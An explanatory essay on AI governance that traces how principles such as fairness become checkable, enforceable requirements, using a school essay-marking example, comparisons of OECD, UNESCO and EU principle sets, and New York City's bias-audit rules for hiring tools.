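# From Ethical Principles to Enforceable Rules for AI

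## The steps between a principle and an enforced rule

AI governance means the rules, institutions and working practices by which societies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it began as short public statements of values. From about 2016, governments, companies, professional associations and the Pope endorsed lists of aims for AI, such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Hardly anyone objects to these aims, but they give a parent with a complaint, or an inspector with one day to spend in a school, nothing to check. Turning them into a rule that an inspector can check and a court or regulator can enforce takes several steps, usually carried out by different people, and much can go wrong between them.

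### Four levels, from principle to evidence

A *principle* is a general statement of a value that AI should respect, with no test for whether anyone has met it. A *requirement* states what a named party must do or achieve, specifically enough that someone else could check. An *instrument* is the form in which somebody issues the requirement: guidance, a voluntary commitment, a technical standard, a contract, a statute or a treaty. *Evidence of compliance* is the record, such as test results or signed decisions, that an outsider can use to check whether the named party met the requirement.

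Suppose a secondary school has bought an AI system to give essays their first mark. The principle "AI should be fair" is compatible with almost anything the school does with the system. The ordinary meaning of "fair" allows the vendor to call the system fair because it never sees pupils' names, and a parent to call it unfair because it gives pupils who speak another language at home lower marks than their teachers would.

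A requirement has to choose one meaning of the principle and name the person responsible for meeting it. For example, if a school uses an AI system to mark essays, the rule could be that before releasing marks each term, the head of English must have teachers re-mark 100 essays without seeing the system's marks. Half of the essays must be by pupils who speak another language at home. If the system's average error differs between the two groups by more than 3 points out of 100, the head of English must suspend the system.

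The governing board then picks an instrument. It could put those words in the school's assessment policy, which binds staff, issue them as advice, or write a version into the contract with the vendor. A head of English may face discipline for ignoring the policy but faces no consequences for ignoring advice.

The evidence is a dated spreadsheet of 100 paired marks. Suppose the system marks 1 point below the teachers for pupils who speak English at home and 6 points below them for the others. The 5-point gap exceeds the 3-point limit, so the system has to stop. Anyone with the spreadsheet can check this without asking the head of English.

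Each of these steps involved choices that the word "fair" does not settle, such as choosing home language rather than disability, and 3 points rather than 1. A school that compared the two groups' average marks, rather than the errors in their marks, would be using a different idea of fairness. Steps can also be skipped. A requirement binds nobody, however exact its wording, unless it is part of a policy, contract or law. A binding policy that leaves no records is hardly better, because the board has only the head's word that it was followed.

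Legal writers often use "principle" for a binding requirement, which causes a lot of confusion. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "principle-based" regulation, such as a legal duty to make the most advanced AI systems safe and secure, with "rule-based" regulation, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. A regulator can enforce either duty. The first is more clearly called a *broad rule*, because breaking it has consequences even though officials and courts settle its meaning case by case. The testing duty is a *precise rule*. The paper treats the difference as a sliding scale, on which requirements in the same law can fall at different points.

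### Who is bound, and who checks

A court or regulator can enforce *hard law*, which is binding, while *soft law* guides conduct without legal sanction. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, report a search that found 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies created more than a third, so soft law does not come only from industry. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, even though an internal committee counts as one.

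A document's name does not determine which kind of law it is. Japan's 2025 AI statute works much like guidance. It encourages businesses to cooperate but sets no penalties for those that don't, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI governance really soft* explains. A clause in a school's contract with a software company, on the other hand, can be disputed in court even though no legislature passed it.

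Rules for AI also need to distinguish the people who make a system from the people who use it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls them *provider* and *deployer*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the marking example, the software company is the provider and the school is the deployer. A pupil who asks a chatbot for help with a hobby at home is neither. A school district would be both if it commissioned its own marking tool and ran it under the district's name.

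Two kinds of check are common. An *impact assessment* is a structured forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm and what its owners will do about it. An *audit* examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and is normally done by someone independent of it. The school carries out an impact assessment if, before buying, it writes down that some pupils may lose marks because of their home language and plans the re-marking check. It undergoes an audit if an outsider goes through the spreadsheets a year later.

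Published reports use "audit" and "impact assessment" more loosely than this. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) divides audits into bias audits and regulatory inspections, and impact assessments into risk assessments and impact evaluations. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* also counts studies made after deployment as impact assessments, and lists checklists and questionnaires as the most common tools for making them. DataKind UK's *Understanding the impact of algorithms* reserves "audit" for an evaluation by an outside party. The loose use of that word has legal consequences, because an "audit" in a law may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. It is therefore hard to judge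 how much credit such a law deserves without knowing who does the audit and against what criteria.

### From lists of principles to binding law

People were drafting norms for robots by the early 2000s, but *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) dates the rush to write principles from 2016. Microsoft, IBM and Google published theirs in the first half of 2018, and the OECD and the EU followed in 2019. Chesterman, a legal scholar, complains that people held workshops and retreats to produce these documents but put comparatively little effort into working out what they mean in practice.

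In the report *Decision Points in AI Governance*, Jessica Cussins Newman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley divided this history into three stages. The passage appears in the law-blog post *Operationalising AI ethics* (2020). In the first stage, which began in earnest in 2016, organisations issued principles and strategies, at least 84 of them by September 2019. From 2018, a second group of efforts mapped these documents and found growing consensus on themes such as privacy, accountability and fairness. The third stage, largely from 2019, produced tools and initiatives for putting principles into practice, with much less agreement on how to do so.

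Cussins Newman catalogued 35 of these practical efforts, which varied in kind. Microsoft had an internal ethics committee with seven working groups, and OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months of 2019 because its researchers worried about misuse. Other early tools were closer to something a school or ministry could use. The list in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) includes the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software kit for measuring bias, both from 2019.

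The number of tools has grown enormously since then. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 in the OECD's catalogue as of 17 July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks. Educational tools were the least common type. The count covers tools that people have made and submitted, so it is little evidence of which ones anyone uses.

There is little evidence on whether the tools work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3% came with evidence that their creators had checked them for usability or effectiveness, even counting a hypothetical case study as a check. An unchecked tool may still be good, but a head teacher choosing from the catalogue has no way to tell.

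Binding law specific to AI came mostly after Cussins Newman's account ends. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes the EU as choosing binding rules while regulators elsewhere mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Participants cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, repeated the older complaint that AI principles remain aspirational without practical tools, even though almost everyone now endorses them.

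The three-stage account is a good record of what people published and when, but I think it is too tidy to explain on its own how rules come about, because some of the law came first. The GDPR, the data protection law the EU enacted in 2016, already covered automated processing of personal data. Chesterman goes further and argues that people who call for accountability, non-discrimination and privacy are essentially asking the makers and users of AI to obey laws that most jurisdictions already have.

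It is also unclear why principles came before procedures. Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, offers two explanations. AI may have developed faster than legislators could act, in which case a "principle stage" followed by a procedural one would be expected. Or industry may have favoured guidelines because they were unenforceable, in which case the move to procedure would meet considerable resistance. Both explanations put principles first, so the order of events cannot show which is right, and the amount of resistance is better evidence.

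### The tasks and who does them

The work divides roughly as follows, with the marking system as the running case.

| Task | Who usually acts | In the marking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the principles | Expert group advising a government, company or international body | "AI should be fair" |
| Turn them into requirements | Expert group or regulator, with people who know the setting | The re-marking check and its 3-point limit |
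| Decide how binding to be | Government or governing board | A policy that binds staff, rather than advice |
| Write the law | Legislature | A duty on makers of marking systems to test for bias |
| Fill in the technical detail | Standards body, or the drafters of a code of practice | An agreed method for measuring marking error |
| Assign responsibility | The organisations that provide and deploy the system | The head of English runs the check; the vendor supplies the data |
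| Supervise and enforce | Regulator, auditors, courts | An inspector asks for the spreadsheet |
| Apply the rule day to day | Teacher | A teacher overrides a mark and records the reason |

Some rules skip rows. A school can write and enforce its own policy without waiting for a statute, and one body can do several tasks. The University of California's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* was responsible for both developing ethical principles for the whole university system and recommending ways to put them into operation.

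When the tasks fall to different bodies, someone has to decide which one supplies the detail. Schuett and colleagues suggest asking which body has the expertise and information, how quickly it can update what it writes, whether its incentives match the purpose of the rule, and whether the bodies above it can oversee it. A legislature may be slow to make updates, and a standards body may have poor incentives if the companies it writes for dominate it.

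Existing tools help least with the lower rows of the table. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most tools serve designers and developers while they gather data and build and test models. Far fewer serve an organisation's leaders (in a school, the head), its end-users (the teachers) or the people a system affects (the pupils).

### Why the order is not a straight line

Sometimes the organisations act before regulators do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a policy setting out which dangerous model capabilities would require extra safety measures, and 16 companies committed to something similar at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Schuett and colleagues argue that legislators, regulators and standards bodies did not yet know enough to write such a policy in detail. They recommend that regulators start by overseeing the companies' own policies, and they expect the rules to become more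 precise later.

Regulators can also move in the other direction, from specific rules to broader ones. The US nuclear regulator began with very specific requirements for power plants. From the 1990s it moved towards broader requirements, because the specific ones had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and also seemed too burdensome.

Drafters also revise their texts after people have used them. The EU's expert group attached an assessment list for companies to its 2019 ethics guidelines. Larsson records that more than 350 organisations tried the list in the second half of that year and sent comments, and that the group published a revised version in July 2020. Legislators revise statutes in the same way, but the process is slower and more political. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation less than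 two years after the Act entered into force.

Some laws plan for this, and *On Good AI Governance* (2019), from AI4People, a European forum of academics, officials and companies, gives the EU's 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them as an example. Companies base their codes of conduct on the regulation, public authorities monitor the results, and legislators can update the binding requirements at any time.

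Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a stack of governance instruments that grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. A single instrument can be the foundation for some documents and an extension of others, so a standards body may be basing a standard on a law that legislators are already amending.

Chesterman cites a dilemma, described by David Collingridge in 1980, that gives good reason to expect revision rather than treat it as failure. Early in a technology's life, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harms and more about keeping decisions flexible or reversible.

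In the school, that might mean a date on which the board must review the marking policy. Suppose a teacher notices that the system marks down essays with very short paragraphs, which are common among pupils with dyslexia. The re-marking check compares pupils only by home language, so the system passes every term. The head of English has complied in full, but the board still has to reconsider the requirement.

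## Choosing a set of principles and knowing its limits

A ministry or school board that wants principles for AI can start from an existing set, most likely one from the OECD, UNESCO or the expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018. These sets overlap so much that their wording is a poor basis for choosing among them. They differ more in who backs them and in what endorsers must then do.

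### Three sets to start from

Ministers of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It was the first agreement on AI between governments. Its five principles apply to everyone who develops or runs AI, and cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations, on matters such as research funding and skills, are for governments alone.

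The OECD's 36 member countries and six others signed up to its AI principles at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More have joined since, and Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts Saudi Arabia among ten non-members that have signed. Signing creates a political commitment but no legal duty. A country must sign before it can join the Global Partnership on AI, as the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains.

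The OECD has kept the text up to date. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, misuse, and people's ability to override or shut down a system that behaves badly. The committee in charge must report on implementation within five years of a revision, so a report is due by May 2029.

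The first such report, by the OECD (2024), counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. Forty-one signatories had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Governments supply these data, and the figures measure activity, so a strategy that mentions fairness counts whether or not it changed anything. The report's questionnaire responses are more informative. Some governments had trouble implementing the principles, mainly in turning such general statements into practical measures. They asked for detailed guidance, technical standards and certification.

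Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates the OECD's new guide for companies to 19 February 2026. The guide sets out six voluntary steps, from writing responsible conduct into company policy to providing a remedy when harm occurs. Campaigners had pushed for a stronger text. In OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, they complain that the guide fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment, but credit it with covering steps that many similar laws and standards miss.

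UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership and a much longer text. Its General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021. The text begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It then sets out ten principles and gives governments detailed advice in eleven policy areas.

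The UNESCO text is also more direct about particular uses of AI. It rules out AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) and for mass surveillance, and advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI. But member states apply these provisions voluntarily. The news agency IPS (2021) pointed out that the 193 members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, often against minorities. A government's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how it uses AI.

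UNESCO has followed up mainly by offering help. In December 2022 it launched a method for governments to assess their AI readiness and a separate impact assessment for individual AI systems. India's government released its readiness report at a summit in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. UNESCO also reports helping 60 member states in 2024 to bring the principles into national law and policy, but that figure doesn't show how many laws changed. Turning principles into practice was still on the agenda when delegates met in Riyadh in September 2026 for UNESCO's fourth forum on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

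No government signed the third set. Its authors were 52 experts whom the European Commission chose through an open call. According to Larsson, they included academics, companies such as Google and Bosch, and consumer and digital-rights groups. In April 2019 they published guidelines that rest on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and list seven requirements for putting them into effect:

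- human oversight of AI, and respect for people's ability to make their own choices
- safety, including reliability and resistance to attack
- privacy, along with careful management of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The group called these "requirements", but most are principles in the sense used here. The list has still influenced law more directly than the other two. As Kemp (2025) notes in *AI Governance*, parts of it became binding articles of the EU's AI Act, and the Act's introductory text encourages everyone to consider the rest when writing voluntary standards.

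The table shows where each set puts the values that a school or ministry is likely to care about.

| Value | OECD | UNESCO | EU expert group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | Inside the human rights principle | Own principle | Own requirement, with diversity |
| Privacy | Inside the human rights principle | Own principle | Own requirement, with data governance |
| Human control | Inside the human rights principle | Own principle | Own requirement |
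| Transparency | Own principle | Own principle | Own requirement |
| Safety | Own principle | Own principle | Own requirement |
| Accountability | Own principle | Own principle | Own requirement |
| Environment | Inside the growth and well-being principle | A value, and part of the sustainability principle | Own requirement, with social well-being |
| Public understanding of AI | Inside a recommendation to governments, on skills | Own principle | Not among the seven |

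The difference in the last row is the most relevant to education. A ministry that wants to justify teaching pupils about AI will find more support in UNESCO's text than in the other two.

### What the surveys of principles counted

Several teams have measured how much lists of AI principles agree. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 published guideline documents and sorted their contents by hand into 11 groups of related values. No value appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm and responsibility (60 each), and privacy (47).

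Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), selected 36 prominent documents and found eight themes in them. Fairness was in every document, and privacy and accountability were each in 97%. The largest of these surveys, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents and identified 17 principles, of which transparency was the most common.

The percentages are less comparable than they look. Privacy appears in 56% of one sample and 97% of Fjeld and colleagues' sample, partly because they chose well-known documents, which tend to be thorough. The percentages also depend on where the coders drew the line between two themes. And the surveys count a company's one-page statement as much as a text that 193 states negotiated. They are best read as a history of what people were writing up to about 2022.

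The same few words recur across sets of AI principles, but Larsson notes that the survey of 84 documents also found considerable differences in how the documents interpreted the principles, whom they applied them to and how they proposed to implement them.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The best-known criticism of AI principles is based on this difference between shared words and shared meaning. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) observes that lists of principles for AI resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Those principles have influenced medicine, but they had support from four things that AI development lacked in 2019. The law has since changed some of these more than others.

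**Common aims.** Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells an essay-marking system owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, and the pupil whose essay it marks isn't the customer. The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act, an EU directive on corporate due diligence and some national supply-chain laws now impose binding duties that cover certain AI risks. These duties help by making a company look for harm and deal with it, but they hardly narrow the gap with medicine, because the company may still put its own interests ahead of the pupil's.

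Medicine has centuries of professional norms describing what a good doctor does, and has revised them repeatedly, often after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect. The codes of ethics of the two big computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are shorter and more abstract than medicine's.

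Some evidence suggests that norms remain weak. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation gathered information on 3,000 companies for a report published in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 31% of the companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. Many of the companies only use AI, so the figures are weak evidence about developers in particular.

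**Proven methods**

Hospitals usually apply the four principles to patients through policies, ethics committees and precedents that people have tested and revised over decades. In 2019 the equivalent methods for software existed mostly in universities. Design teams could use them to raise ethical questions, but not to determine how far the finished product reflected the answers.

Companies can now choose from many methods, and Kemp describes two that they commonly use. The US standards institute NIST published a risk management framework in 2023, with a playbook of suggested actions. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. Microsoft obtained this certification for its Copilot assistant in 2025.

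Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed such tools and found that proof is still scarce. Kemp also cites a warning from the Commission's research centre that managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals. A vendor with a certificate has shown that it has procedures, but the school still doesn't know whether the system marks down pupils who speak another language at home.

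**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence to practise. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but that person can keep writing software. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms were possible but unlikely in the near term. This is the most clearly outdated part of the paper, since the EU's binding AI Act entered into force less than five years later. The Act's effect is still incomplete. Kemp expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but legislators have since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Mittelstadt had also suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI, but the Act regulates companies and their systems and does not license engineers.

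### Why agreement on a word settles so little

Suppose legislators and professional bodies closed all four gaps. One part of Mittelstadt's argument would survive, because it concerns logic rather than institutions.

"Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people disagree about what they mean, and the disagreement may not show until someone has to act on them. Turning such a word into a requirement involves choices that the word does not settle, as it did with the marking check. So general agreement on the principle is not enough to justify the requirement, and whoever writes the requirement has to justify it separately.

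In the school example, a parent may ask why the essay-marking system is allowed to keep running with a gap of 3 points between the two groups of pupils. The board needs its own reasons, such as how much two teachers typically differ when marking the same essay. It can't just cite the 193 states that endorsed fairness, because they could all accept the principle and still disagree about whether a 3-point gap is acceptable. A law that set the limit at 3 points would bind the school but wouldn't settle whether 3 was the right number.

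Principles still have some content. A rule that deducts marks from pupils because of the language their parents speak, for example, fails on any reading of "fair". Mittelstadt also concedes that vague words are useful because they let people adapt a requirement to its setting. The complaint is that people treat a compromise over wording as agreement on what to do.

Mittelstadt wants clear procedures for implementation and review, and more case studies of commercial systems in use that could inform sector-specific rules. He also proposes directing ethical scrutiny at companies and their business models, not only at individual developers. He expects disagreement to continue and sees it as a sign that people are taking the questions seriously.

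### Ethics washing, and what principles gave legislators

A harsher criticism is that vague principles suit the people who sign them. *Ethics washing* means publishing ethical commitments to gain credit or delay regulation without changing conduct. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, applied the phrase to the group's own work. Larsson recounts that Metzinger described how industry representatives and their allies had softened draft prohibitions on uses such as autonomous weapons. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argues more generally that each new set of company guidelines works against binding law.

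Metzinger's account is first-hand, though it comes from one participant who lost the argument. Evidence about companies in general is harder to interpret. UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice* gives data on 3,000 companies, of which 44% reported having an AI strategy and one in ten had publicly committed to a governance framework. Most of these companies are better described as neglectful than as ethics washing, because ethics washing requires a public commitment and they haven't made one.

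*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, most of them only once. In 2024 the articles mentioned "ethics" 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. OpenAI had also tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word "ethics". The paper connects this pattern with ethics washing. The counts do show that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety, which may leave out questions of justice. But a company that barely mentions ethics is doing little to improve its image by using the word, and the counts cannot show whether OpenAI's conduct matched its statements about safety.

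Defenders of shared principles reply that legislators needed a common vocabulary before they could write law. The OECD has good evidence for a narrow version of this claim. Both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI adopted its updated definition of an "AI system". Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on its principles for their national strategies, and the United Kingdom and Israel did so for their strategies on regulation. The OECD is the source for these accounts of its own influence, but anyone can compare the definitions. It is harder to assess how much the principles influenced governments, because a government may cite the OECD for a policy it would have adopted anyway.

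Voluntary principles can help legislators and also give companies an excuse, so the charge that they keep binding law away and the reply to it can both be true. The charge looks weak for the EU, which passed a binding statute five years after its expert group reported, though the law might have come sooner or been stricter without the principles. The charge deserves more weight where governments have signed principles and passed no binding law.

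### Does reading a code change what people do?

Principles might also directly influence the people who build AI. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short scenarios about ethical decisions in software work and reported what they would do. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM's code and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

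The experiment used hypothetical cases and showed participants the code only once, and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. It also tested a professional code, so it has no bearing on whether the OECD's principles influence a government ministry. Still, people usually behave at least as well in a questionnaire as they do under a deadline, so the result is discouraging for anyone who plans only to circulate a list of principles.

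Research on other kinds of work supports this. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Organisations that enforce a code probably differ in other ways too, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect. Even so, a school should check whether staff follow its rules before polishing its principles if it only has time for one.

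### Questions to ask before adopting a set

None of the three sets of principles is binding by itself. Governments have made a political commitment to the OECD's and UNESCO's texts, so citizens and journalists can at least hold them to it. Nobody has made a comparable commitment to the expert group's list, and a company that wants to know its legal duties in the EU should read the AI Act instead. A school board that adopts any of the three sets must also specify which staff must do what.

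The OECD describes its principles as complementary and does not rank them, and the expert group did not rank its seven requirements either. UNESCO goes furthest in addressing conflicts between values. It acknowledges that they can occur and calls for an assessment of each case, but any restriction of human rights must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

Even that much helps with the marking system. To check for unfair errors, the school has to record which pupils speak another language at home, but privacy is a reason not to keep such records. The board can use UNESCO's test to ask specifically whether less data would do, although the test doesn't settle the matter. The school needs the home language of 100 pupils for the termly check, and it can delete the record once it has compared the marks.

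**Who reviews it, and when?** The OECD's committee has a deadline for its review. UNESCO offers methods and support but leaves member states to monitor their own policies. The EU's expert group was temporary, so its 2019 list won't be updated, even as legislators keep amending the law that grew out of it. A board that copies the list into its own policy should set a review date and name someone to bring the policy back to the board.

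## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

*Specification* means deriving requirements from a principle for a given system and setting. Seven decisions cover most cases: what the harm is, whom the requirement protects, who must meet it, what they measure, what result counts as failing, what evidence they must produce, and what happens if they fail.

New York City's rules on automated hiring are a good example because employers have published results under them. The rules come from New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), which covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then had to specify what an audit must calculate. It published two drafts and held a hearing on each before issuing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

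### The seven decisions

The first step is to state the harm, and it helps to describe it as something that happens to a person. "Bias in recruitment," which is still a principle, can be restated as the harm "a screening tool turns down qualified women more often than equally qualified men." This wording also suggests that the measure should take qualifications into account.

The other decisions depend on each other, so drafters usually have to revisit them. They may choose a measure and then find that nobody holds the data for it. In hiring, for example, an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so an auditor can't easily count how many the tool rejected wrongly. The school with the essay-marking system can check its tool's marks more easily, because its teachers can re-mark the essays and compare.

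New York answered most of the seven questions but barely addressed two. An employer is responsible for having the audit done even if the software vendor arranges it, according to the city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (DCWP, 2023). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per instance.

| Decision | Question to answer | New York's answer |
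| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | What goes wrong? | A hiring tool favours some groups over others |
| People protected | Which groups does the check compare? | Sexes, races or ethnicities, and combinations of the two |
| Duty-holder | Who must act? | The employer or employment agency |
| Measure | What does someone calculate? | The impact ratio |
| Threshold | Which result counts as failing? | None |
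| Evidence | What record must exist? | A yearly audit by an independent auditor, with a public summary |
| Consequence | What follows from failing? | A fine for using a tool without an audit, but nothing for a bad result |

Once a draft has an answer in each row, its writers can find most of its mistakes by asking whether someone could meet the requirement and still cause the harm, or avoid the harm and still fail the requirement.

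### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The *selection rate* for a group is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the men's impact ratio is 0.50/0.50, or 1, and the women's is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

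US agencies have long applied the *four-fifths rule* to this ratio. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, which passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may still win in court despite a disparity. Once someone shows that a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. For example, a tool that tests whether lifeguard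 applicants can swim might have a low ratio for some group and still be lawful.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official basis. It comes from federal guidelines adopted in 1978. As of July 2026, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November withdrawing its own version of those guidelines, effective January 2027. The National Law Review reports that the agency has also removed its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools from its website. Title VII, the underlying civil rights statute, has not changed, so rejected applicants can still sue.

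EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the EEO-1 report, a yearly form on which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. New York defined the groups in its audits using the categories on that form. Borrowing a definition saves drafters a lot of argument, but the city may now have to write its own list because of a federal decision unrelated to hiring software.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. According to the DCWP guidance, the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 for some group can keep using it under this law if it has had the audit done, published the summary and notified applicants. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination law go to the Commission on Human Rights rather than the DCWP.

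To illustrate an audit, the city's DCWP made up an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example's results, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 and white men 0.47. The example ends with the table of results because the employer isn't required to do anything further about them.

There is a reasonable case for a law like the city's, which requires disclosure but sets no pass mark. People disagree about where a pass mark should be, and a low ratio can have an innocent explanation. Publishing the numbers lets applicants, journalists and lawyers decide which tools to look at more closely. But disclosure is useful only if outsiders can find the numbers and tell which employer and which tool they describe.

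An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's made-up examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They make up 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, and 7 of them advance. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90. A ratio that one person can change this much is poor evidence about the tool, which is a good statistical reason to leave it out.

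Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this exclusion falls on the people the law is meant to protect, and they want the city to drop the 2% rule. Both work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, for example, make up about 0.04% of New Yorkers, so they would hardly ever be included. The exclusion does harm such groups, but removing the rule would mostly add noise. The auditor still has to publish an excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can already work out the missing ratio. Combining several years of data for small groups would probably help them more.

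### Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The city doesn't let auditors infer this information, for instance from a name. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were.

This can change the result so much that the same published ratio is compatible with both a clear disparity and no disparity. If 50 applicants of unrecorded sex join the 100 men and 100 women in the example, and 10 of those 50 advance, the published ratio for women is still 0.8. If all 50 are women, 50 of 150 women advanced, so the women's rate is 0.33 and their true ratio is 0.33/0.50, or about 0.67. If all 50 are men, 60 of 150 men advanced, so the men's rate falls to 0.40 and the women's true ratio is 1.0.

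A reader of a real audit may know even less, because the summary must include the number of people whose category is unknown but not how many of them advanced. If all 50 of these people were women and none advanced, the women's ratio would be 0.53.

### Tools that give a score

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer sets the cutoff. These tools don't select anyone, so they have no selection rate. The city's first draft would have compared the groups' average scores. The final rule instead uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

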